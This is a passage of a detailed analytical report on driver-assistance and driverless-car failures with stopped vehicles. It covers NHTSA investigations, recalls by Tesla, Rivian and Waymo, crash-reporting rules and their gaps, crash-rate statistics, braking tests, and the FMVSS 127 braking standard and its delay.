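With rare exceptions, a car using driver assistance can hit a stationary vehicle only if both the car and the driver fail to avoid the collision. Investigators who find both failures in every crash they compare therefore learn almost nothing about which one mattered more.

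Neither learned vision nor radar can fully explain why driver-assistance systems miss stopped vehicles. A 2007 Cadillac manual, reproduced in ManualsOnline's *Stationary or Very Slow-Moving Objects*, warned that adaptive cruise control (ACC) might not react to stopped vehicles, and that the car might accelerate towards one that appeared when the lead vehicle changed lanes. That system almost certainly contained no neural network. Cars without radar have also missed vehicles ahead. The problem also affects cars meant to drive themselves. In 2026, NHTSA opened a case on Avride after videos showed its cars failing to slow or stop for vehicles that were stationary or moving slowly.

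The pattern supports the more modest claim that several quite different designs have trouble with a stopped vehicle in the lane, and that people have died in crashes involving at least three companies' products when the supervising driver failed to make up for it. This is a good reason to test any new system for this situation, whatever sensors or software it uses, but it gives no reason to expect one repair to work for all of them.

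NHTSA has 211 frontal crashes for Autopilot and six for Ford, but these counts can't be used to rank the designs because they come from different periods, fleets of different sizes and different reporting systems. Within Tesla's fleet, NHTSA found late or missing driver reactions across all hardware versions, which suggests that changing the sensors did not solve the supervision problem. That finding doesn't show whether cars without radar missed more stopped vehicles, because nobody has counted how many stopped vehicles each version encountered.

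To isolate a cause, investigators have to change one factor and hold the rest steady. NHTSA took a step toward this in its letter to Ford, where it asked how BlueCruise is separately affected by the hazard's type and motion, the closing speed, the street lighting, the hazard's tail lights and flashers, and its position and angle in the lane. Tesla could run the same tests on Full Self-Driving, because they only require measuring what the car does. NHTSA also asked Ford for the reasons for each braking threshold, which would be harder to give for an end-to-end model without separate thresholds. Tesla would have to explain the behaviour through the driving examples and rewards it used in training.

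## Recalls and software updates, and whether they worked

A software update changes one part of a system across a whole fleet, so it is a rough test of whether the company correctly diagnosed the cause of the crashes. Crashes should become rarer if the update fixed the real cause. If they continue at the same rate, the company either misjudged the cause or fixed it badly, and further evidence is needed to tell which.

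### Looking for flashing lights

In late September 2021, six weeks after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla sent some of its cars an update to detect emergency vehicle lights. HotHardware's *Tesla Takes Action To Remedy Its Autopilot Accident Issues With Emergency Vehicles* quotes the new text in the Model 3 and Model Y manual. If the car detected such lights at night on a high-speed road with Autosteer on, it would slow down, sound a chime and remind the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. Once the lights were out of view, it would return to cruising speed.

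This was a sensible shortcut. Flashing lights are probably easier to detect in the dark than a truck parked at an angle, and a car can slow down before it has pinpointed the truck. But the update could not have helped in Culver City, where the crash happened in the morning, and it would not help with a broken-down car that has no flashing lights.

Tesla did not file a recall. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) reminded the company that a manufacturer must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, even if it fixes the defect over the air. The agency asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. It also asked which incidents had prompted the update and why some cars could not receive it.

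In its most useful question, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess how the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each emergency-scene crash already under investigation. Tesla could at least have tried to answer by running the new software on any recordings it still had from the crashes. NHTSA's later crash analysis can't be used to answer that question because it doesn't separate cars with the update from cars without it.

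A recall would have left a better public record, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and the remedy in a recall and report every quarter how many vehicles it has fixed.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA about the agency's analysis of Autopilot crashes. In the defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It left the cause blank and said it was acting "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA has since written that its own work "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in that report, which overstates how much the two agreed.

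NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes.

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers override the steering without noticing that only the cruise control is still on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull; overriding the steering then switches off both functions |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
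| Drivers disengage immediately after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes helps the car recognise a stopped vehicle or brake for it. The recall addressed how drivers supervise the car, so it could reduce crashes only by making drivers look up more often or by keeping the least attentive ones from using Autopilot.

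Tesla had updated about 90% of the recalled cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% (2,007,492) by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures only measure delivery of the update, so a car counts as remedied even if its driver never turns on the optional single-pull setting.

### Twenty crashes after the remedy

When NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 in late April 2024, it knew of 20 crashes in Teslas that already had the remedy. In nine, the front of the car struck something in its path. In six, the car lost traction, and in five, the driver accidentally overrode the steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in any of the 20 crashes.

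The crash counts from before and after the remedy can't show whether it worked, only that it did not end any of the three types of crash. NHTSA had linked 467 of these crashes to Autopilot over about five and a half years, or seven a month, compared with twenty in four and a half months after the remedy, or fewer than five a month. But the remedy reached cars gradually, some crash reports arrive late, and the earlier average includes years when Tesla had far fewer cars on the road.

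A test without any crashes was more informative. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's vehicle research centre could not find a difference in when driver warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. If that result is typical, many drivers got much the same supervision after the recall as before, so further crashes would be little help in judging whether NHTSA was right to blame weak supervision.

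NHTSA was also concerned that the single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Five of the 20 crashes were of the type the setting was meant to address, but NHTSA does not say whether it was on in those cars. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation, and had released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes, which NHTSA thought might belong in the recall. If crashes declined, it would be hard to tell whether the recall or these other updates caused the decline.

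NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week on Autopilot with and without the remedy, by model and hardware version. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how much each change would reduce crashes. NHTSA's target date passed in December 2024, and the agency does not appear to have announced a result.

### Rivian: a change to recognition

Rivian, which makes electric pickups and SUVs, blamed its software more directly. On 14 May 2025, an R1S with Highway Assist, the company's partial automation, switched on hit the vehicle in front at 6 mph in stop-and-go traffic, and nobody was hurt.

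Rivian attributed the crash to a "one-time functional limitation due to a misclassification at a very low speed" in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585*, filed with NHTSA in September 2025. It described the remedy as "changes to how objects are classified in these extremely rare circumstances". The recall covered 24,214 vehicles, and more than 99% of them already had the new software.

This is a rare public admission that recognition failed, but Rivian left the space for the cause blank and did not say what the software had misclassified, or as what. The subject line of NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Hands-Free Highway Assist Software May Incorrectly Identify Other Vehicles* (2025), suggests that the object was a vehicle. Neither document specifies whether it was stationary, and "changes to how objects are classified" could mean a retrained network or a new hand-written rule.

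The dates are also slightly odd. Rivian says it started building vehicles with the new version on 13 May, the day before the crash, and released it to owners on 3 June. If vehicles built from 13 May had the new version from that day, Rivian cannot have written the fix in response to this crash. But those vehicles may have received it later, before delivery.

Rivian changed recognition but listed no change to driver monitoring, though it noted that the driver had also failed to brake. Tesla changed driver supervision and left recognition alone. Either remedy could reduce crashes, since the car and the driver both have to fail for one to happen. Rivian's fix is almost impossible to check from crash counts, because the company knew of only one crash beforehand, and a year without a second would be unsurprising even if the fix did nothing.

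### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars drive without human supervision, and the company owns all of them, so it can update the whole fleet and record what each car does. That should make it easier to tell whether Waymo's recall over stopped school buses worked.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The rule had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers call this a regression, in which a change to one part of a system breaks something that used to work. The fault was in prediction and planning, since the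 cars had detected the bus and stopped.

In October, Waymo identified the problem that led its cars to pass school buses illegally, and it had updated every car by 17 November. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email sent a week later, Topka (2025) asked the company about a fix and cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall. By then it believed that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

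The incidents continued, and the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). When NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, it wrote that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". NHTSA will use the query, which covers 2,895 cars, to look for the causes of the later incidents.

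The fix may have failed, but the fact that most of the incidents came after it doesn't prove that. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after the fix. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the autumn of 2026, the later period was about four times as long, even without the summer holidays, so most of the incidents would have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had halved. Waymo's fleet also grew. Outsiders can't calculate a rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

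Some of the later incidents also had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. This would still have happened if the software update had worked perfectly, because the mistake was the remote worker's. NHTSA therefore has to separate the incidents by cause to judge the update, though it can count all of them to judge whether children are safer.

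Other recalls suggest that Waymo's cars have a wider problem with staying stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice on one day in November 2026, once because they entered closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### No part to inspect

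When a carmaker recalls a cracked wheel, an engineer can measure the replacement and load it until it breaks. A hand-written rule is nearly as easy to check: anyone with access to Tesla's code could confirm that it had shortened the delay before a hands-on-wheel alert at low speed. A retrained network differs from the old one in perhaps millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether it will now recognise a fire truck parked at an angle.

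Testing the new network on recordings of the old failures is worthwhile, but it shows only that the network handles those scenes. The network may still fail on a similar truck in different light, or have become worse at something else. Waymo validated its August release before using it widely and still missed the problem with school buses.

The software also keeps changing while investigators study it. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car through a parking lot while its owner supervises by phone, after cars hit parked vehicles, gates and garage doors. Tesla released six updates during the investigation, some of them to improve obstacle detection, according to Electrek. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, citing the fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents. According to CBT News, the agency did not rule out a defect. Frequent updates benefit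 owners if they work, but they leave less time to measure how well each version performs.

### How many miles would prove a fix?

The hardest problem is that these crashes are rare. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, has had four known crashes in about a billion hands-free miles, or roughly one every 250 million miles. Suppose Ford releases a fix and wants to use crash-free miles to show that the rate has at least halved.

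If crashes happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is

*P*(no crash) = e^(−*mr*)

Let *r*₀ be the old rate. Ford needs a distance so long that, if the new rate were still as high as *r*₀/2, a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*mr*₀/2) = 0.05, so *m* = 2 ln(20)/*r*₀ ≈ 6/*r*₀

Six times 250 million miles is 1.5 billion miles, more than BlueCruise owners have driven hands-free so far, and a single crash in that distance would invalidate the result.

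A good fix could also easily fail this test. If the update exactly halved the rate, Ford should expect three crashes in 1.5 billion miles and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. For an 80% chance of seeing none, the fix would need to prevent about 96% of the crashes. Ford could settle for showing that the rate had fallen at all, or collect data over more miles and allow some crashes.

| What Ford wants to show | Miles needed | Crashes allowed | Chance that a fix that halves the rate passes |
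|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has at least halved | 1.5 billion | 0 | 5% |
| The rate has fallen | 750 million | 0 | 22% |
| The rate has fallen | 4.9 billion | 12 | 82% |

In the last row, Ford would expect about 19 crashes without the fix and ten with it.

These figures are optimistic because they treat the old rate as known. Four crashes in a billion miles are compatible with a true rate from about one per 100 million miles to one per 900 million. The calculation also assumes that Ford learns of every crash, that drivers keep driving on the same kinds of road, and that the software doesn't change again before those miles are driven. Tesla's larger fleet would cover the distance much sooner, but Tesla also updates its software often.

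Counting events more common than crashes gives results much sooner. Waymo's problem became clear within weeks because the company and the school district could count every time a car passed a bus, although nobody was hit. For partial automation, a carmaker could count how often drivers brake hard because the cruise control has not slowed for a stopped vehicle. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings with and without the remedy. Those counts would show a change within days, but more warnings could mean either a stricter monitor or less attentive drivers.

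## Crash-report databases and crash-rate studies

Companies supply the data for the main US database on partial automation, so it includes only what they know about crashes. Ford learned of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes weeks late, one from an internet forum and the other from the NTSB.

### What companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which makes named companies report certain crashes. It now covers 106 companies, from large carmakers to comma.ai. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of these things happened:

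- somebody died
- somebody went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a car or truck
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles

The company must report the crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it, and can face a fine of up to $27,874 a day if it doesn't.

At 70 mph a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the order includes crashes in which the driver had taken over well before impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, wants to shorten the window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), arguing that drivers need time to take control back and may be confused about whether the system is on, and that a new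 window would make it harder to compare years. Five seconds would probably have been enough for most of the emergency-scene crashes, since Autopilot shut off less than a second before impact on average. But it would miss crashes in which the driver switched the system off ten seconds before impact without realising it.

The long window also brings in crashes that the software did not cause. In 2026, a Tesla killed a grandmother in her home in Katy, Texas, and the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB, he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Fortune, 2026). The database still includes such a crash if the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

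The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report a death, a hospital case or a collision with someone outside a vehicle. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for the change. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes.

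NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of partial-automation crashes when the only trigger was that a vehicle was towed away, though it kept that trigger for driverless cars. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rule rather than from fewer crashes. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, objected that the new rule left out some crashes and did little about underreporting.

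In March 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the reporting programme for three years. It confirmed the plan in May after receiving 14 comments, most of them supportive, and said it intended to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted NHTSA to drop partial automation from the order. It argued that the agency would still get plenty of data from owners' complaints and its older early-warning reports, and that a programme covering so many new cars should go through normal rulemaking.

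The argument about procedure is reasonable, but the older reports are a poor substitute. According to Roach, they arrive quarterly, don't identify cars with partial automation, and include a death only if somebody has already made a claim or alleged a defect. NHTSA says reports under the order have informed many investigations. For example, it cited them when it opened a 2025 investigation into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving.

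### Why Tesla files most of the reports

By the NTSB's count, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Of the other carmakers, one filed 99, one filed 60, eight filed between 10 and 31, and nine filed fewer than 10.

Tesla makes far less than 85% of the cars with partial automation. An industry study of other makers, which account for 80% of the US passenger fleet, found that 54% of their 2023 models had lane centering. Telematics, a car's mobile data link to its maker, was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports and about a quarter of other makers' reports.

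Based on these percentages, removing the reports that came by telematics would leave Tesla with about 415 and all other makers combined with about 325, reducing Tesla's share from 85% to 56%. The data link's real effect is probably smaller, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from owners or the news anyway.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in crashes. Tesla's drivers may use partial automation more often, or on more difficult roads, and the system may perform worse in some situations. The reports don't show whether or how much each of these factors contributes. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone, and that the data should not be treated as representative.

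Even the totals are uncertain. NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports a year on partial automation, more than the NTSB counted in four and a half years, and says recent reporting is consistent with this. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the data. Reporting may have grown very quickly in 2026, or counting methods may differ, since one crash can produce several reports and updates.

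### How Ford found out

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks afterwards, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details.

The car in Philadelphia had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but Ford had not designed that data to include whether BlueCruise was on. The car in San Antonio made no call, probably because the owner had not enabled the function. Ford also collected driving data from both cars through other programmes, but that data did not include airbag deployment, one of the order's triggers.

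Ford filed 35 reports up to December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16, and the source of 11 is unknown. Two list telematics as the source, but one of these involved a system still under development, and in the other the driver told Ford, according to its description. There is therefore no clear case of telematics alerting Ford to a customer's crash.

The order allows this because a company's duty begins only when it has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that a company able to receive data from its cars should have to look for reportable crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, but this still misses crashes that nobody tells the company about. The current rule even gives companies a reason not to look, since a maker that improves its data link will file more reports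 and appear to have more dangerous cars. The NTSB's recommendation that new cars notify their makers of crashes automatically would remove much of the advantage of not looking.

### What the recorders leave out

When investigators did examine the two Fords, they needed the company's help to find out whether BlueCruise had been on, which local police could not have established on their own. Ford in turn needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system to read that system's module.

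The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved no data, and Ford suggested that the crash might have cut its power. But police photographs and video show the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so at least part of the car still had power. The NTSB never found out why the module saved nothing. A separate stream of BlueCruise data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and the same programme captured none of the trip in Philadelphia.

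Both cars also had a standard event data recorder, as nearly all new US cars do. Federal rules for these recorders cover basic measurements such as speed, but not whether partial automation was on. The European Union requires more data.

| Rule | Recording before a crash | Does it cover driver assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| US, before the latest amendment | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | No |
| US, as amended in December 2024 | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | No |
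| EU, as described by the NTSB | 30 seconds | Yes, through the status of each safety and accident-avoidance system |

The EU rule has applied to new passenger models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. A recorder that logs adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic steering effectively shows whether both were running, even though the rule doesn't mention partial automation by name. The US regulator, NHTSA, had planned to propose adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025.

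Data recorded under a rule like the EU's would have shown whether BlueCruise was on, but probably not why it failed to respond. To determine why, investigators need to know what the sensors detected and how certain the software was. The most informative evidence from Philadelphia, the fused sensor readings, existed because Ford had chosen to save it. The NTSB's list of minimum data for new cars covers whether each system was available, on or faulty, and which alerts it gave, but not which objects it detected. A carmaker could therefore comply fully and still leave investigators unable to tell whether a system failed to recognize an object or had a high threshold for responding to it.

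### Two Teslas stopped on the highway

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semi-truck clipped it and pushed it into another semi-truck, and the Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. The highway patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

Electrek found what is almost certainly the same crash in Tesla's reports to NHTSA by matching the place, month, time and model (*Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*). The entry lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a second case from the same month. Another 2020 Model 3 had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. A Ford pickup hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.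 Tesla again reported that driver assistance was engaged.

In these crashes the car with driver assistance was the stationary vehicle. It may have braked for something that was not there, or the system may have stopped it after the driver fell ill. The public files don't show why the car stopped, because Tesla withheld the account of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating conditions. Electrek says Tesla withholds the same three fields in 99.9% of its reports.

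These are the only three fields that the order lets a company claim as confidential business information. Tesla makes that claim, and the Dutch vehicle regulator sealed its safety review of Full Self-Driving at Tesla's request when it approved the system in April 2026. The stated reason in both cases is commercial secrecy. That reason could plausibly apply to version numbers, since a competitor could combine them with release dates to estimate which updates had more crashes. It is far less clear what a competitor would gain from knowing whether a car was on a suitable road.

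The account of the crash is the most valuable field for studying crashes with stopped vehicles, because it could include details such as another vehicle having just moved out of the way. It might also contain technical details worth protecting, but NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific confidential passages, so they can often protect a detail without hiding the whole account. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical information is a trade secret, but wants a strong presumption that details of crashes on public roads are public.

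NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments. The agency can read the full reports, so the redactions mainly obstruct outside researchers, local investigators and families. It keeps a field confidential until its chief counsel rules on the company's request.

### The missing miles

Even a complete, unredacted list of crashes would not give a crash rate. For that, one also needs the miles driven with the system on, which NHTSA doesn't collect under the order. If a company files *N* reports, hears about a share *c* of its reportable crashes, and its customers drive *m* miles with the system on, the rate is

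*r* = *N* / (*c* × *m*)

The order supplies only *N*. The table below uses the 2,439 reports that Tesla filed and the 60 that another maker filed, but its mileages and shares are invented.

| Company | Assumed miles | Assumed share of crashes heard about | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5 billion | All | 0.49 |
| Tesla | 20 billion | All | 0.12 |
| Maker with 60 reports | 200 million | All | 0.30 |
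| Maker with 60 reports | 200 million | A quarter | 1.20 |

If both companies learn of every crash, Tesla's crash rate is 1.6 times the other maker's if Tesla's cars drove 5 billion miles, and less than half the other maker's if they drove 20 billion. If Tesla learns of every crash but the other maker learns of only a quarter of its own, the other maker has the higher rate at either mileage.

In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report these miles. NHTSA now says that the order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare products, and that the agency can request mileage during investigations. This fairly describes the order's purpose, and NHTSA has asked both Tesla and Ford for mileage figures. But its investigators can treat the answers as confidential, so the public may never see a crash rate.

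The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also complains that the data aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven. Its members could supply at least some of the missing numbers, but the Alliance doesn't propose in its letter that they do so for partial automation.

### Tesla's own comparison

In 2021, Tesla reported one crash for every 4.41 million miles driven with Autopilot and cited a national average of one for every 484,000 miles, according to Klender on the news site Teslarati. Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot was about nine times safer than the national average.

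The two figures probably count different crashes, since Tesla mostly learns of those that deploy an airbag or similar device. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national figure covers police-reported crashes, the national average for crashes with a deployment would be about one per 2.7 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from a factor of nine to 1.6.

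Road type could account for much of the remaining difference. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Teslas were also newer than the average car and had automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers may also take over when conditions get difficult, which leaves the easier miles to Autopilot. A fair comparison would use similar cars on similar roads and count the same kinds of crash.

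### Partial automation against emergency braking alone

A 2024 study by Cicchino for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance functions, such as AEB and forward collision warning (FCW). It used Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The choice of comparison cars matters because cars with partial automation usually have AEB and FCW too, and research has found that these two functions reduce crashes by themselves.

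After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study did not find lower crash rates in cars with partial automation. The NTSB cites the study's conclusion that these systems are mainly a convenience. The study is better evidence than Tesla's figures because it compares cars that are much more alike. It also supports the NTSB chair's view that hands-free systems don't improve safety, although data on these older Nissans and BMWs do not directly test hands-free driving.

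The study compares cars by equipment, so an effect is harder to detect if owners seldom use the system. If they used it for 10% of their miles and the crash rate was otherwise the same everywhere, halving the rate on those miles would reduce total crashes by only 5%, and doubling it would increase them by 10%. A study could easily miss either change unless it included a very large number of crashes. Failing to find a benefit therefore does not establish that there is none. The cars are also old, and newer systems may be better at driving or worse at keeping people attentive.

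Collisions with stopped vehicles are too rare to affect overall crash rates much. At Tesla's national average of one crash per 484,000 miles, a billion miles would produce about 2,000 crashes. The four known BlueCruise collisions in roughly that distance would be 0.2% of that total. Partial automation could make this kind of crash several times more common without detectably changing the total crash rate.

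## Braking tests and the problem of false alarms

Collisions with stopped vehicles are too rare to stand out in crash rates, but engineers can stage them on a test track. They drive the car towards a target in its lane and record whether the car warns or brakes in time. The result holds only for the speed, light and target they chose, and for years they tested at speeds far below those of the two fatal Ford crashes.

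NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Euro NCAP have run such tests for about a decade. NHTSA runs its tests through the New Car Assessment Program, which also produces its star ratings. The table compares the three organisations' tests with the two crashes, using speeds from the NTSB report. The last column shows the distance a car needs to stop at 1 g once its brakes are fully on.

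| Test or crash | Speed towards the stopped vehicle | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA rating, automatic emergency braking (AEB) | 25 mph | 21 ft |
| IIHS, until 2025 | 25 mph | 21 ft |
| IIHS, protocol of April 2025 | 43 mph | 62 ft |
| NHTSA rating, forward collision warning (FCW) | 45 mph | 68 ft |
| Euro NCAP | up to 50 mph | 83 ft |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 175 ft |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 187 ft |

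The 2022 Mach-E did well in all three programmes. This is compatible with the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because a test at 25 mph requires much less of the sensors. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force, a car can pass the test by recognising the target from 28 feet away. In San Antonio, the Ford had to recognise the Honda at night from at least 208 feet, where the Honda looked about a seventh as wide as it would from 28 feet.

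Euro NCAP also tests cut-outs, in which a lead car changes lanes and reveals another vehicle two or three seconds ahead. The car under test goes no faster than 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving, which makes it much easier for radar to pick out. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on a Mach-E.

Stopping for a stationary target would be much harder. At 56 mph, a stopped car two seconds away is 164 feet ahead, and automatic braking needs about 121 feet to stop, so the software would have half a second to detect the car and start braking. At 75 mph, it would have about a tenth of a second.

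The US ratings are changing more slowly than the IIHS tests. In December 2024, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* updated the AEB requirements and added four other driver-assistance functions, starting with the 2026 model year. The agency then postponed the changes, including those to the braking tests, by a year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that a carmakers' group had complained that NHTSA had not published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests.

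### A federal braking standard

A carmaker can sell a car that scores badly in ratings, but the car must meet federal safety standards. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set a standard for automatic braking. In May 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) established Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

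Under FMVSS 127, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at any speed up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, automatic emergency braking must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. A car that began braking a few feet from the target at 75 mph could apparently comply. The requirement to avoid a collision ends below the 70 mph limit on the road where the San Antonio crash happened, and close to the speed at which Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles.

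The standard's requirements at night are less clear. The NTSB writes that the requirements also apply in darkness with low-beam headlights, and concludes that FMVSS 127 addresses the circumstances of both Ford crashes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's summary (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), mentions darkness only for pedestrians. If this narrower description is right, a car could meet the standard without showing that it brakes for a stopped car in the dark.

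Harris and colleagues also give the definition of a lead vehicle as a test vehicle in the same lane that faces the same way. This definition excludes the diagonal fire truck in Culver City and the side-on Tahoe in Key Largo. A network that recognises the backs of cars perfectly could pass every test and still miss both vehicles.

### Why the deadline may move to 2031

Most carmakers have to comply from 1 September 2029, but the industry has opposed the rule from the start. In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA made small changes in November 2024 but kept the main requirements, which the Alliance's president called "a disastrous decision". The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April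 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension in its headline as already made, but the agency must first take comments for 60 days and then issue a final rule. Until it does, the 2029 deadline remains in force. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and the danger of unexpected braking, so it may change other parts of the rule too.

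The agency's main reason is that in preliminary rating tests of 2025 models, AEB had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said its administrator, Jonathan Morrison. This appears to conflict with NHTSA's position in 2023, when it cited its 2020 research as showing that higher-speed tests were practicable. The two statements could both be true if some cars pass on some runs but few pass every time, but the press release gives no pass rates.

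Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that the industry already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. A week later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

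But a car can have AEB, as the 2022 Mach-E did, and still be a long way from meeting FMVSS 127. The advocates' better argument is that carmakers have less reason to improve performance at 60 mph while the tests that help sell cars stop at 25 or 45 mph. NHTSA's test results are evidence that the 2029 date is demanding, but they don't show that carmakers would miss it if they had to meet it.

### Braking from 146 feet

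Even if the standard doesn't require a car to stop from 75 mph, a braking system built to stop a car from 62 mph should help at higher speeds. In its example, the NTSB makes its usual assumptions that the car decelerates at 1 g and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. At 62 mph (91 feet per second), the car covers 18 feet in those 0.2 seconds and needs another 128 feet to stop, or 146 feet in all.

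Now suppose the same car is traveling at 74 mph (108.5 feet per second) and starts braking at the same point. It covers 22 feet before the brakes take hold, leaving 124 feet. The impact speed is

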